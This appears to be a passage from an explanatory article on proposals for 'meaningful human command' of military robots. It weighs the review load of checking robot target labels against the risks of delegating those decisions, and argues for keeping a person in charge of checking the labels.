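If one person can't check every label from several robots, an army could give the robots more freedom. Hepworth and colleagues propose doing this through "meaningful human command", an alternative to "meaningful human control", which is a popular but disputed standard for keeping people responsible for military machines. They argue that control assumes machines have little autonomy and people manage every detail, which becomes a handicap as each person takes charge of more robots.

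The proposal borrows from mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The commander states the intent, assigns roles, sets constraints and monitors progress. For a patrol in the market, a commander might tell the robots to watch the road to the checkpoint, stay 30 metres away from people, and report anyone who carries a long object towards the gate. The robots would then choose their own routes and positions.

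This could reduce the review load. If only a tenth of the flagged people go near the gate, the four robots produce about 17 reports an hour instead of 168, and the operator can check them all in under nine minutes.

Mission command works partly because people trust each other, and the Australian military doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use bases that trust on competence at the assigned task. A commander can't judge a robot's competence at finding rifles without knowing its hit rate and false-alarm rate in a similar town. A sergeant can also ask what an unclear order means, or see that the situation has changed and the order no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, concluding that whether machines can follow several of the principles of mission command depends on the context.

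The proposal rests on argument and an imagined military scenario, and the field trials support it only partly at best. The crews at Fort Carson preferred to do many tasks by hand even after substantial training, so soldiers may not want to delegate more. But the robots they used were early prototypes, and DARPA's vehicles have since become much better at driving.

Armies could start by letting the robots drive themselves while a person still checks the target labels. A robot that picks a bad route usually loses time or gets stuck, and its operator can see that on a map. A wrong label on a bystander may get that person killed, and nobody can tell it from a correct label without checking the picture.
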